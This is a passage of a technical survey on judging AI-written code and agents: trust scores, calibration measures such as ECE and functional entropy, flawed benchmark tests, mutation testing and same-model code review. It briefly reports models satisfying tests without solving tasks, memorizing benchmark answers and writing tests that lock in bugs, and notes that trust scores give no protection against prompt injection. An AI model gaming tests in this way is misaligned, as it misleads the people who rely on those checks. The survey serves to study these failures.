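In Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a successful task produces a good signal for both policy compliance and output quality, while a failed task produces a bad signal only for output quality. Microsoft reasons that an agent can fail without breaking any rule.

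This can give strange results. Suppose all five inputs start at 500 on the 1,000-point scale. One success raises compliance and quality to 550 each, which adds 22.5 points to the total. One failure lowers quality to 450, which takes off only 10. Now suppose an agent fails nine tasks in ten but breaks no recorded rule. Its quality input settles around 100, its compliance input climbs towards 1,000, and the other three stay at 500. Leaving decay aside, its total settles around

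0.25 × 1,000 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.55 × 500 = 545.

The agent's final score would be higher than its starting score and above 500, the level at which the specification's defaults generally permit actions.

The score is also only as accurate as the reports it is based on. The tutorial's sample code records a successful task whenever a tool call succeeds. The $8,841 refund returned "success", so it would raise the agent's score. A similar score for a tool server would have the same weakness, since a server can return last month's exchange rate without producing an error. Even an accurate history has limited value against prompt injection, because an agent that has paid a thousand correct invoices will have a high score when it first reads a web page containing malicious instructions.

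### No test against later failures

Microsoft's calibration guide suggests score thresholds for particular actions. For releasing software, it recommends 800 in regulated industries, 700 in ordinary companies and 500 for internal experiments. Calibration normally means comparing scores with observed failure rates, but neither the guide nor the specification's account of the scoring reports any test of whether agents with higher scores fail less often afterwards. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that the toolkit comes with more than 9,500 software tests. Such tests can show that a program computes a score as intended, but not that the score predicts how an agent will behave.

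A basic validation of the scores wouldn't be hard. A company could record its agents' scores at the start of a month, have people check a sample of each agent's actions during the month, and see whether agents scoring above 700 made fewer mistakes than those scoring between 500 and 700. It would also need to check whether the score predicts mistakes better than a count of past failures.

Such a test matters more if companies start to share scores. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual proposal from October, would attach a runtime trust score to an agent's identity. A company that receives a score of 700 from an agent whose owner it doesn't know would need to know which rules produced the score and how often agents with that score fail.

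## Confidence scores for generated code

Researchers can test confidence scores for generated code much more quickly than trust scores for agents. They give each program a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance it is correct. Then they run the program's tests and compare the results with the scores, although the tests miss some faults. If a coding agent gave its new refund tool a score of 0.95, a reviewer could read that as a 95% chance of being correct only if about 95% of programs with that score were correct.

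### Four ways to get a score

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model again after it has written the code, this time for how likely the code is to be correct. The model outputs a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers call this verbalized confidence. In a variant called P(True), the second prompt is a true-or-false question about whether the code is correct, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

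The model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a program can get a confidence score without a second prompt by averaging these probabilities over the whole output or taking the lowest one. The score measures how likely the text was according to the model, not what the code does, so a common mistake can get a high score.

A third way is to have the model write the same program several times and measure how many versions behave alike. If the request has only one right behaviour and the versions behave differently, some of them must be wrong.

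The fourth way is to train a separate predictor on past examples, as Meta did with its Diff Risk Score for code changes. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. One type of probe reads them before the model writes its first token, so it could flag a difficult request before any code is generated. These probes learn to predict whether several samples would disagree, not whether the code is correct. They are a substitute for sampling that takes less compute but misses the same kinds of errors.

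| Method | Access it needs | Extra cost per program |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | Ordinary text replies | One short model call |
| Read token probabilities | Token probabilities, which some providers don't return | Almost none |
| Sample ten more programs and compare | Ordinary text replies | Ten more programs and 10 to 55 comparisons |
| Train a probe | Hidden states and a set of training examples | Almost none after training |

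*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating one Python program with GPT-4o cost about 0.4 cents. Scoring it cost about ten times as much: 3.6 cents for ten more samples and between 0.2 and 1 cent to compare them. Using five extra samples instead gave a score of nearly the same quality for about half the price.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of programs that are right. Researchers sort the programs into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compute

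ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of programs in bin *b*, *N* is the total, and the other two terms are the share of correct programs and the average score in that bin.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. It gives 60 of them a score of 0.9, and 70% of these are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.6, and 50% of these are right. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16.

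The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

In the example, each of the 42 correct programs scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and each of the 18 wrong ones adds 0.81. Each of the 20 correct programs scored 0.6 adds 0.16, and each of the 20 wrong ones adds 0.36. Dividing the total of 25.4 by the 100 programs gives a Brier score of 0.254. Lower is better for both measures.

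A scorer can beat this one on both ECE and Brier score and still be useless. Since 62 of the 100 programs are right, giving every program 0.62 yields an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.236, but a reviewer can't use identical scores to decide which programs to check first.

### Why good ranking isn't good calibration

Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 0.9 and 0.6 scores in the example have an AUROC of 0.60, and the constant score has 0.5.

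Halving every score in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.60, because the order stays the same, but raises the ECE from 0.16 to 0.23. Good ranking is enough for a team that only has time to review a tenth of its changes, but a team that wants to merge every change that has at least a 95% chance of being correct also needs calibrated scores.

Bouchard and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python problems show that a confidence score can be well calibrated but rank programs poorly, or the reverse. The average token probability, a geometric mean over the whole program, had an ECE of only 0.015 but an AUROC of 0.58. Its ECE was low because the scores averaged about 0.9 and the model solved 91% of the problems, but the scores hardly separated right programs from wrong ones. The lowest token probability ranked the programs much better, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its ECE was 0.82. Nearly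 every program contains some token the model was unsure about, so this score is usually far too low.

### Functional entropy

Two programs can differ in every line and still do the same thing, so comparing their text is a poor test of agreement. Bouchard and colleagues group programs by behaviour instead:

1. The model writes one program by always choosing the most likely token, and ten more with some randomness.
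2. The first program starts the first group.
3. A second model, the judge, compares each further program with one member of each existing group and decides whether the two would give the same outputs for all valid inputs.
4. If the judge finds a match, the program joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
5. The functional entropy is *H* = −Σ *P*(*C*) ln *P*(*C*), where *P*(*C*) is the share of programs in group *C*.

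For ten programs split 7, 2 and 1,

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten behaved differently, *H* would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a confidence of about 0.65.

This number describes the whole set of programs, so it stays at 0.65 even if the user receives the program that matches no other. A related measure, the functional equivalence rate, is the share of the other programs that match the delivered one. It would be 6 out of 9 for a program from the largest group and zero for the program that matches no other.

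Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the samples share. Suppose the request for a refund tool doesn't mention a limit, and all ten versions accept any positive amount, so any of them would pay out $8,841 on a $40 order. They form a single group, so *P*(*C*) = 1, the entropy is zero and the confidence is 1. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) samples programs from several models, which could expose a mistake that only one of them tends to make, but would probably not help when the request leaves something out.

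### Deciding whether two programs behave alike

No method can always decide whether two programs are equivalent, so every way of grouping them is an approximation. The ensemble method runs all the programs on the same inputs and groups those with identical outputs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) does the same, but treats each type of crash as an output and accounts for how far apart the groups are. Neither method requires knowing the correct outputs, but both need inputs that make differing programs produce different outputs. If every test refund is below the cap, a refund tool with a cap and one without it end up in the same group.

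In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) group programs by symbolic execution, which analyses a program using symbols instead of specific input values. Their system declines to answer when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

A judge model doesn't have to run any code, which helps when the code needs a private database. Bouchard and colleagues checked their judge by running some of the programs. For Python, about 96% of the judge's groups of two or more contained only programs with identical outputs on the tests. The judge also split off 10% to 18% of the programs that gave the same outputs as others. A wrong split makes the score too low, which adds some review time, while a wrong merge makes it too high.

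### How well the scores rank programs

Bouchard and colleagues tested five models on 1,711 problems: 1,055 in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in the database language SQL. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models:

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
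| Certainty at the least certain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Average token probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |

Functional entropy or one of two closely related measures came first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The advantage is clear for Python but small for Java, where two of the three wins were by less than 0.005. The Java results are odd because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python contest problems but only 53% of the Java problems, even though those are mostly basic exercises. Some of the Java "failures" may come from vague problem descriptions, and no confidence score can predict those well.

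Functional entropy was also fairly well calibrated without adjustment, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.15 on Python. On SQL, it ranked GPT-4o-mini's queries best, although only 21% of them were correct. Bouchard and colleagues advise using a better model when accuracy is that low.

All the tasks were short and self-contained, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Better models might make functional entropy less useful if more of their remaining mistakes are shared across samples. In the Python results, functional entropy had its lowest AUROC with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is weak evidence of this.

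### Correcting scores with Platt scaling

If a score is consistently too high or too low, a simple formula can correct it. Platt scaling fits a curve to past scores and outcomes:

corrected score = σ(*wp* + β), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here *p* is the original score, and *w* and β are chosen to fit programs whose correctness is known. For the 100 programs above, *w* ≈ 2.82 and β ≈ −1.69 change a score of 0.9 to 0.7 and a score of 0.6 to 0.5. The ECE on those programs falls from 0.16 to zero, and the Brier score from 0.254 to 0.226.

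The AUROC stays at 0.60 because a single curve with a positive *w* never changes the order of the scores. If the original score hardly separates correct programs from incorrect ones, the curve becomes nearly flat and gives every program about the same score, much as the constant 0.62 does. The correction also depends on future programs resembling past ones.

### One uncertain token in a long revision

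*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that change existing code. Most tokens in a revision copy the existing code, so an average over the whole output can hide the model's uncertainty about the one decision that matters. Suppose a revised refund tool has 200 tokens. The model gives 199 of them a probability of 0.99, but gives only 0.2 to the token that decides which amount to compare with the limit. Compared with a revision in which every token has a probability of 0.99, that one token lowers the geometric mean only from 0.990 to 0.982, but lowers the minimum token probability from 0.99 to 0.2.

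They compared two whole-output averages with three fine-grained scores, which use only the least certain tokens. The tests covered 14 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on three tasks:

- repairing 777 ordinary bugs flagged by a code checker
- repairing 1,041 security faults flagged in the same way
- revising code in response to 900 comments from human reviewers

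They also tried local Platt scaling, which fits several curves instead of one. A program groups similar revisions, using the original scores and numerical summaries of the code, then fits a separate *w* and β for each group. A new revision gets its group's curve. If it fits no group, it gets the overall curve or keeps its original score.

The results for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, one of the stronger models, show the pattern. A revision counted as correct here if it brought the code closer to the human solution. Each cell gives the ECE and the number of score bins, out of ten, that the corrected scores fell into:

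| Task | Whole-output average, one curve | Lowest token probability, one curve | Lowest token probability, local curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 0.05, 2 bins | 0.05, 7 bins | 0.03, 8 bins |
| Security repair | All scores in 1 bin | 0.06, 6 bins | 0.05, 6 bins |
| Review comments | 0.28, 2 bins | 0.22, 6 bins | 0.13, 8 bins |

In the bug-repair row, the whole-output average has the same ECE as the lowest token probability with one curve, but the average uses only two bins, so a team could hardly set a useful threshold with it. The lowest token probability was the best overall choice across all models and tasks.

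Local curves helped most with review comments, probably because a reviewer can ask for almost anything while a code checker has a fixed list of rules. One curve can't fit such varied requests, especially when new ones differ from those in the training data.

Whole-output averages ranked code revisions made in response to review comments better than fine-grained scores did, although the averages were worse calibrated. A comment often allows several good solutions, so a low token probability may only mean that the model was choosing between them.

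The gains from local scaling are probably also somewhat overstated, because Lin and colleagues report results for the grouping settings that worked best, apparently on the test data itself. They found that 20% to 40% of the test cases, or 180 to 360 labelled cases, were enough to choose good settings for review comments. A team would also have to choose its own definition of "correct". A revision can move closer to the human solution and still not work, so a score of 0.8 on this measure doesn't mean an 80% chance of working code.

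### False Trust in insecure code

Code can work correctly and still be open to attack, so a score for whether code works may be a poor guide to whether it is secure. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 100 Python tasks that tend to produce security faults. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures, for a total of 36,000 programs. A program counted as secure only if it passed all its functional tests and withstood a test attack. Between 12% and 15% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, compared with 16% to 17% of Gemini's and 5% to 7% of Qwen's.

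Their main warning measure, False Trust, is the share of all programs that are insecure but have a confidence score of 0.8 or above:

| How they got the score | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states a number | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| Token probabilities | 84.2–85.0% | 82.7–83.5% | Not available |
| The model lists possible weaknesses first, temperature 0 | 42.3% | 57.8% | 31.8% |
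| The same, temperature 0.8 | 1.0% | 19.1% | 8.7% |
| Share of the 20 programs that passed the security check | About 1% or less | About 1% or less | About 1% or less |

The last row is good by construction because its score is the share of programs that passed the check, which on average has to match the check's results. Anyone who can compute this score already knows which programs failed.

A model can also reduce False Trust by giving every program a low score, so the low rates at temperature 0.8 are limited evidence that the scores are accurate. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini's False Trust with this method was 0.9% and its Brier score was 0.12. Giving every program a score of 0.122, the share of programs that were secure, would have produced a better Brier score of 0.107.

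False Trust is the share of all a model's programs that are insecure but score 0.8 or more, and for GPT-4o-mini it was 33.9%. In their discussion, Siddiq and colleagues instead write that the model's code is insecure about 33% of the time when it scores above 0.8. That rate should be much higher. Only about 14% of the model's programs were secure, so even if all the secure ones scored 0.8 or more, at least 70% of the high-scoring programs would be insecure.

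Part of this overconfidence comes from the prompt, which told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, even though programs that failed those tests counted as insecure. When Siddiq and colleagues looked only at programs that worked, the ECE for stated confidence fell from 0.464 to 0.294 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.252 to 0.153 for Gemini and from 0.413 to 0.286 for Qwen. The models were still overconfident, but less so. This suggests that teams should run the functional tests before asking for a security score, although that step removed 46% to 86% of the programs in the study.

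The models did much worse on 125 tasks in which they had to fix a known security fault in a real project. False Trust was 83.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 70.1% for Gemini and 73.9% for Qwen. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly every insecure fix a score of at least 0.8, so a gate with that threshold would have stopped almost none of them. Many of the fixes did not build, which also counted as insecure.

The table with these results gives rates of 16.9%, 9.6% and 9.0% for stated confidence on the 100 Python tasks, much lower than those in the earlier table. Siddiq and colleagues don't explain the difference. The deterioration on real projects is large whichever set is right, but the exact rates for the Python tasks are uncertain. They may also not apply to current models, because the experiments ran in February 2026, when GPT-4o-mini was already a year and a half old.

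Siddiq and colleagues also used low scores to trigger automatic repairs. After correcting the scores with a trained predictor, they sent programs scoring below 0.5 back to the model for up to three repair attempts. At most 2.4% of these programs became secure, and the repairs broke about 70% of the working programs from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. With these models, a team would do better to send low-scoring code to a person.

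## Tests and automated review as evidence that code is correct

Researchers judged the confidence scores above by running tests, so any flaws in the tests affect their findings. A test runs the code on a particular input and compares the result with an expected one. Code that passes may still fail on other inputs, and the expected result may be wrong.

A test can therefore pass faulty code, such as the refund tool with the flat $500 cap. It can also reject correct code. For example, a test that requires the exact message "Amount exceeds limit" will fail a correct tool that words its refusal differently.

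### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model gets the issue and the old code and writes a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests, including some from the programmers' own pull request.

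In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a working patch with a different function name failed.
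- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked features that the problem description left out. One pull request had fixed three issues, but the description covered only one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI's summary describes all of the 59.4% as problems whose tests reject correct solutions, which fits the first two groups better than the third. The figure also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and flawed tests can cause such failures. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500, and the 362 unaudited problems may include more.

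A team's own CI probably rejects correct code for these reasons less often than a benchmark does, because a programmer or coding agent can usually read the failing test and rename the function, which a model taking the benchmark can't do.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Codex agents then investigated each one in its repository by running tests and examining failed attempts, and a researcher decided whether it was broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30%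 of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in only 4.1%. Both figures could be too low, because nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

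The pass rate also looks suspicious. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at most 73% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Thin tests could explain this, and so could memorization, which OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that was not requested in the issue but is described in the project's later release notes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) points out that models also sometimes satisfy tests without solving the task.

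### Patches that pass but that maintainers would not merge

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the SWE-bench Verified tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, including 265 that had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They didn't know which patches came from a model.

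The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models scored 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests before this correction, and 24 points lower after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

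The maintainers rejected some of the passing patches for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code, which better tests might have caught. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, which tests aren't meant to check, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. The models also had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

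METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one issue. That share is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the samples were very different. OpenAI chose problems that o3 kept failing, while METR included failures by older models, whose failures were probably more often due to wrong code. With only 27 issues, the true share among issues like METR's could be as high as about 19%.

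### Scoring the tests with mutants

One way to find weak tests is mutation testing, which means breaking the code on purpose and checking whether any test fails. Chawla and Koul used it to evaluate tests built from recorded runs. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of these broken versions, called mutants, that the tests detect.

Suppose the refund tool contains this code:

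```
left = paid - refunded
if amount > left:
    refuse()
else:
    pay(amount)
```

It has two tests, both for a $40 order with no earlier refunds. One asks for $8,841 and expects a refusal, and the other asks for $20 and expects a payment. Four mutants give these results:

| Change to the code | Request for $8,841 | Request for $20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | Pays | Refuses | Killed |
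| The check disappears | Pays | Pays | Killed |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Refuses | Pays | Survives |
| `paid - refunded` becomes `paid + refunded` | Refuses | Pays | Survives |

The two tests together run every line of the code, but the mutation score is 50%. Each surviving mutant points to a missing test. A test that requests the full $40 would kill the third mutant, because that mutant rejects the request. A test that requests $30 after an earlier refund of $20 would kill the fourth, because that mutant pays it.

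Some mutants can't be killed because the change doesn't affect what the program does. For example, `left < amount` means the same as `amount > left`. These equivalent mutants lower the score unfairly, and someone has to recognise and remove them. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes how Meta's ACH system divides mutation testing among three agents. One creates faults of a particular kind, another looks for equivalent mutants, and a third writes tests to catch the remaining faults.

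A more serious limitation is that mutation testing treats the current code as correct. If the refund tool has no limit and a test asserts that it pays $8,841, the test passes. It can also kill mutants that stop the payment, which raises the mutation score even though the test requires the buggy behavior.

A model given buggy code can write tests that require the buggy behavior. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, describe a Java method for comparing two texts. The buggy version returned "false" when the two texts were the same but had different data types. A model given this version wrote a test requiring "false", while the same model wrote a test requiring "true" when given the correct version. If a programmer later fixed the bug, the first test would fail and could block the fix.

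They studied how well mutation scores predict the detection of real bugs. Eleven models, two of which ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, wrote more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a bug. A set of tests detected the bug if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one. When the models had received the fixed version, the results were:

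- **Between models**, the mutation score was a good guide. Models with higher scores also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Branch coverage, the share of the code's possible paths at each decision that the tests run, did equally well. These correlations use only 13 data points, so the true values could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96.
- **Within one model**, the correlations were weak. If a model's tests for one group of methods had a higher mutation score than its tests for another, that said little about which group's bugs they would catch.
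- **The number of tests** was a poor guide in every comparison.

When the models received the buggy version, coverage no longer predicted which bugs the tests would catch. Zhao and colleagues didn't compute mutation scores in this case, because mutation testing needs tests that pass on the current code, and a test that exposes the bug fails on it.

A team can therefore use mutation scores to choose a model for writing tests, and use the surviving mutants to find gaps in the tests. A high score doesn't prove that new code from a coding agent is correct, since that code may contain the bug the tests should find.

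### What agents put in their tests

Coding agents change tests more often than other contributors do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Agents wrote or co-wrote 48,563 of the commits. About 23% of the agents' commits changed tests, compared with 13% of the others.

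The study's main subject is mocks, stand-ins that replace a real component such as a database during a test. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but they are only useful if they behave like the components they replace. For example, suppose the refund tool's test uses a mock database that returns 40 for a $40 order, while the real database stores amounts in cents and returns 4000. The test passes, but the live tool allows refunds of up to $4,000.

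Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. The paper's abstract gives these as shares of all commits, but the detailed results show they are shares of test commits. The difference gives reviewers a reason to check whether an agent's tests ever use the real components, but it doesn't prove that agents use too many mocks. Hora and Robbes didn't measure whether the tests with mocks missed more bugs, and agents may work more often on code that needs mocks, such as code that calls outside services.

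Agents also write temporary tests while they work on a problem. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Three of the six models show how little the amount of testing had to do with success:

| Model | Runs in which it wrote a test file | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
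| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |

These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. For each model, the number of problems solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents' test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. The agents seem to have used the files largely to see what the program was doing, which may be helpful but leaves few checks for CI to run.

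The number of tests is also a poor guide to their quality. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether agents' tests catch deliberately broken code, found that better models write fewer tests but target them more precisely. A pull request with fifty new tests may therefore be no safer than one with five.

### How OpenAI's code reviewer works

A reviewer can object to faults that no test covers. OpenAI trained a version of Codex to review pull requests, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how they decided what it should report. A comment is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

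*p*·*S* − *V* − (1 − *p*)·*F* > 0.

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if it is correct, *V* is the cost of having a person check it, and *F* is the further damage from a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would cost an hour to fix later, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 60% chance of being right is worth 36 − 5 − 4 = 27 minutes. The break-even point is

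*p* = (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*) = 15/70,

or about 21%. A comment about a spelling mistake that saves two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes five.

If a bug could pay out $8,841 by mistake, the formula favours commenting even when the reviewer is quite unsure. But each false alarm also makes people less likely to read the next comment, and that effect is hard to include in *F*. OpenAI put precision first and accepted somewhat lower recall, reasoning that programmers will bypass a noisy reviewer. A team can change this balance through written instructions in its repository.

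Earlier automatic reviewers mostly received only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines. This is fast, but the reviewer can't see how a change affects the rest of the program. If a diff makes the refund tool expect dollars instead of cents, the fault may be in another file that still sends cents. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training for code review improved the results further. People judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The test combined repository access with running code, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

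OpenAI also uses automatic checks as graders while it trains models to write code, but it uses a separate system to review real pull requests. A training grader should catch as many mistakes as possible. Its false alarms matter less because no person has to read them, and it can use extra information about what the task requires. A pull request reviewer often has to work out what the programmer intended, and its false alarms take up people's time. If OpenAI used one system for both, the model that writes code could also learn to satisfy the reviewer, for example by writing overcautious code that annoys programmers.

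Outside teams can build a similar reviewer into their own CI. In OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a CI job runs Codex with a standard review prompt and gets its findings in a fixed format. An ordinary program then posts them as comments on the relevant lines.

### What an author's change proves

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments and after 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The 46% and 53% are shares of comments, so they don't show what share of Codex's pull requests needed a correction.

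A code change after a review comment is reasonable evidence that the author found the comment useful, but it doesn't prove that there was a bug. The author may have made a harmless edit to settle the matter. Authors also often had Codex make the change, which takes so little effort that they may not have examined the comment closely. A comment may be correct even if the line is unchanged, since the author may have agreed but thought the problem too small to fix.

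The gap between 46% and 53% may exist because the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, because people care less about code they didn't write, or because the two groups of pull requests contain different kinds of work. OpenAI considers the rates similar enough to conclude that the reviewer still works on Codex's code.

None of these figures measures recall. A serious bug in one of the 64% of Codex pull requests that got no comment wouldn't affect them. OpenAI did test the reviewer on bugs that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones even with a small computing budget, but it found more of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. Cutting the budget also hurt its performance more on Codex's code. The test set doesn't include bugs that every earlier reviewer missed.

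Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix. That would be much better evidence, but they give no numbers. They warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. This is a real danger at OpenAI, where the system reviews every pull request. Trębacz names overreliance as a risk again in a talk with the same title as the post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

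### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

OpenAI uses the same model to write code and to review it. The review prompt attributes the change to "another engineer", but that doesn't give the model different knowledge. If the model assumes that a refund tool needs no limit when writing the code, it may make the same assumption when reviewing it. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex's code and in people's code. A fault that the model misses in both roles produces no comment, so the comparison could easily miss it too.

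Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier writes better tests than the model that wrote the code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and wrote its own tests. Other sessions, without access to the builder's conversation, then wrote further tests. To compare the tests, the researchers used 46 faults planted in reference versions of the services, all of which passed a small set of basic tests. They repeated everything five times:

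| Who wrote the tests | What they received | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification and its own code | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, new session | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, new session | Specification and code | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, new session | Specification first, code later | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, new session | Specification first, code later | 85.1% |

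A new session of the same model caught more faults than the builder's tests did. The two did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, so the difference came from only 12. In one service, for example, retrying a payment must not charge the user twice, even if the user has logged in again in the meantime. The builder had programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests would not have caught a later change that broke it.

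GPT-5.5, the verifier from another company, did no better than the builder. The study compared only one pair of models, so this doesn't show that a second provider is useless. GPT-5.5 may be weaker at this task, and it used only about half as many tokens as the best Claude verifier.

The main worry about using one model as both builder and verifier is that the verifier will repeat the builder's misreading of the specification. The study couldn't test this because the builder's final programs were all correct. The results support using a new session for the verifier, which takes little effort, but they don't show that a new session is independent enough to avoid repeating the builder's mistakes.

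The extra tests also caused false positives. Used as a gate, the tests from the best verifier would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Some of these blocks came from a bug in the researchers' own test program, which ran some valid tests incorrectly. With the bug fixed, the tests would still have blocked 8 of 15, although only 0.7% of them were wrong. If one failing test is enough to block a change, a single wrong test can block correct code. With 0.7% of tests wrong and independent errors, a set of 100 tests has about an even chance of containing at least one wrong test. A team should therefore let someone dispute a failing test instead of treating every failure as a fault in the code.

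### What a proof establishes

A proof about a program can cover every input that its specification allows, as in VeriGuard, though the VeriGuard tests didn't show how much the proof itself contributed. Sion and April suggest using proofs instead of tests for critical guarantees where the code is suited to it. They describe correct software with two conditions:

*P* ⊨ *S* and *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*.

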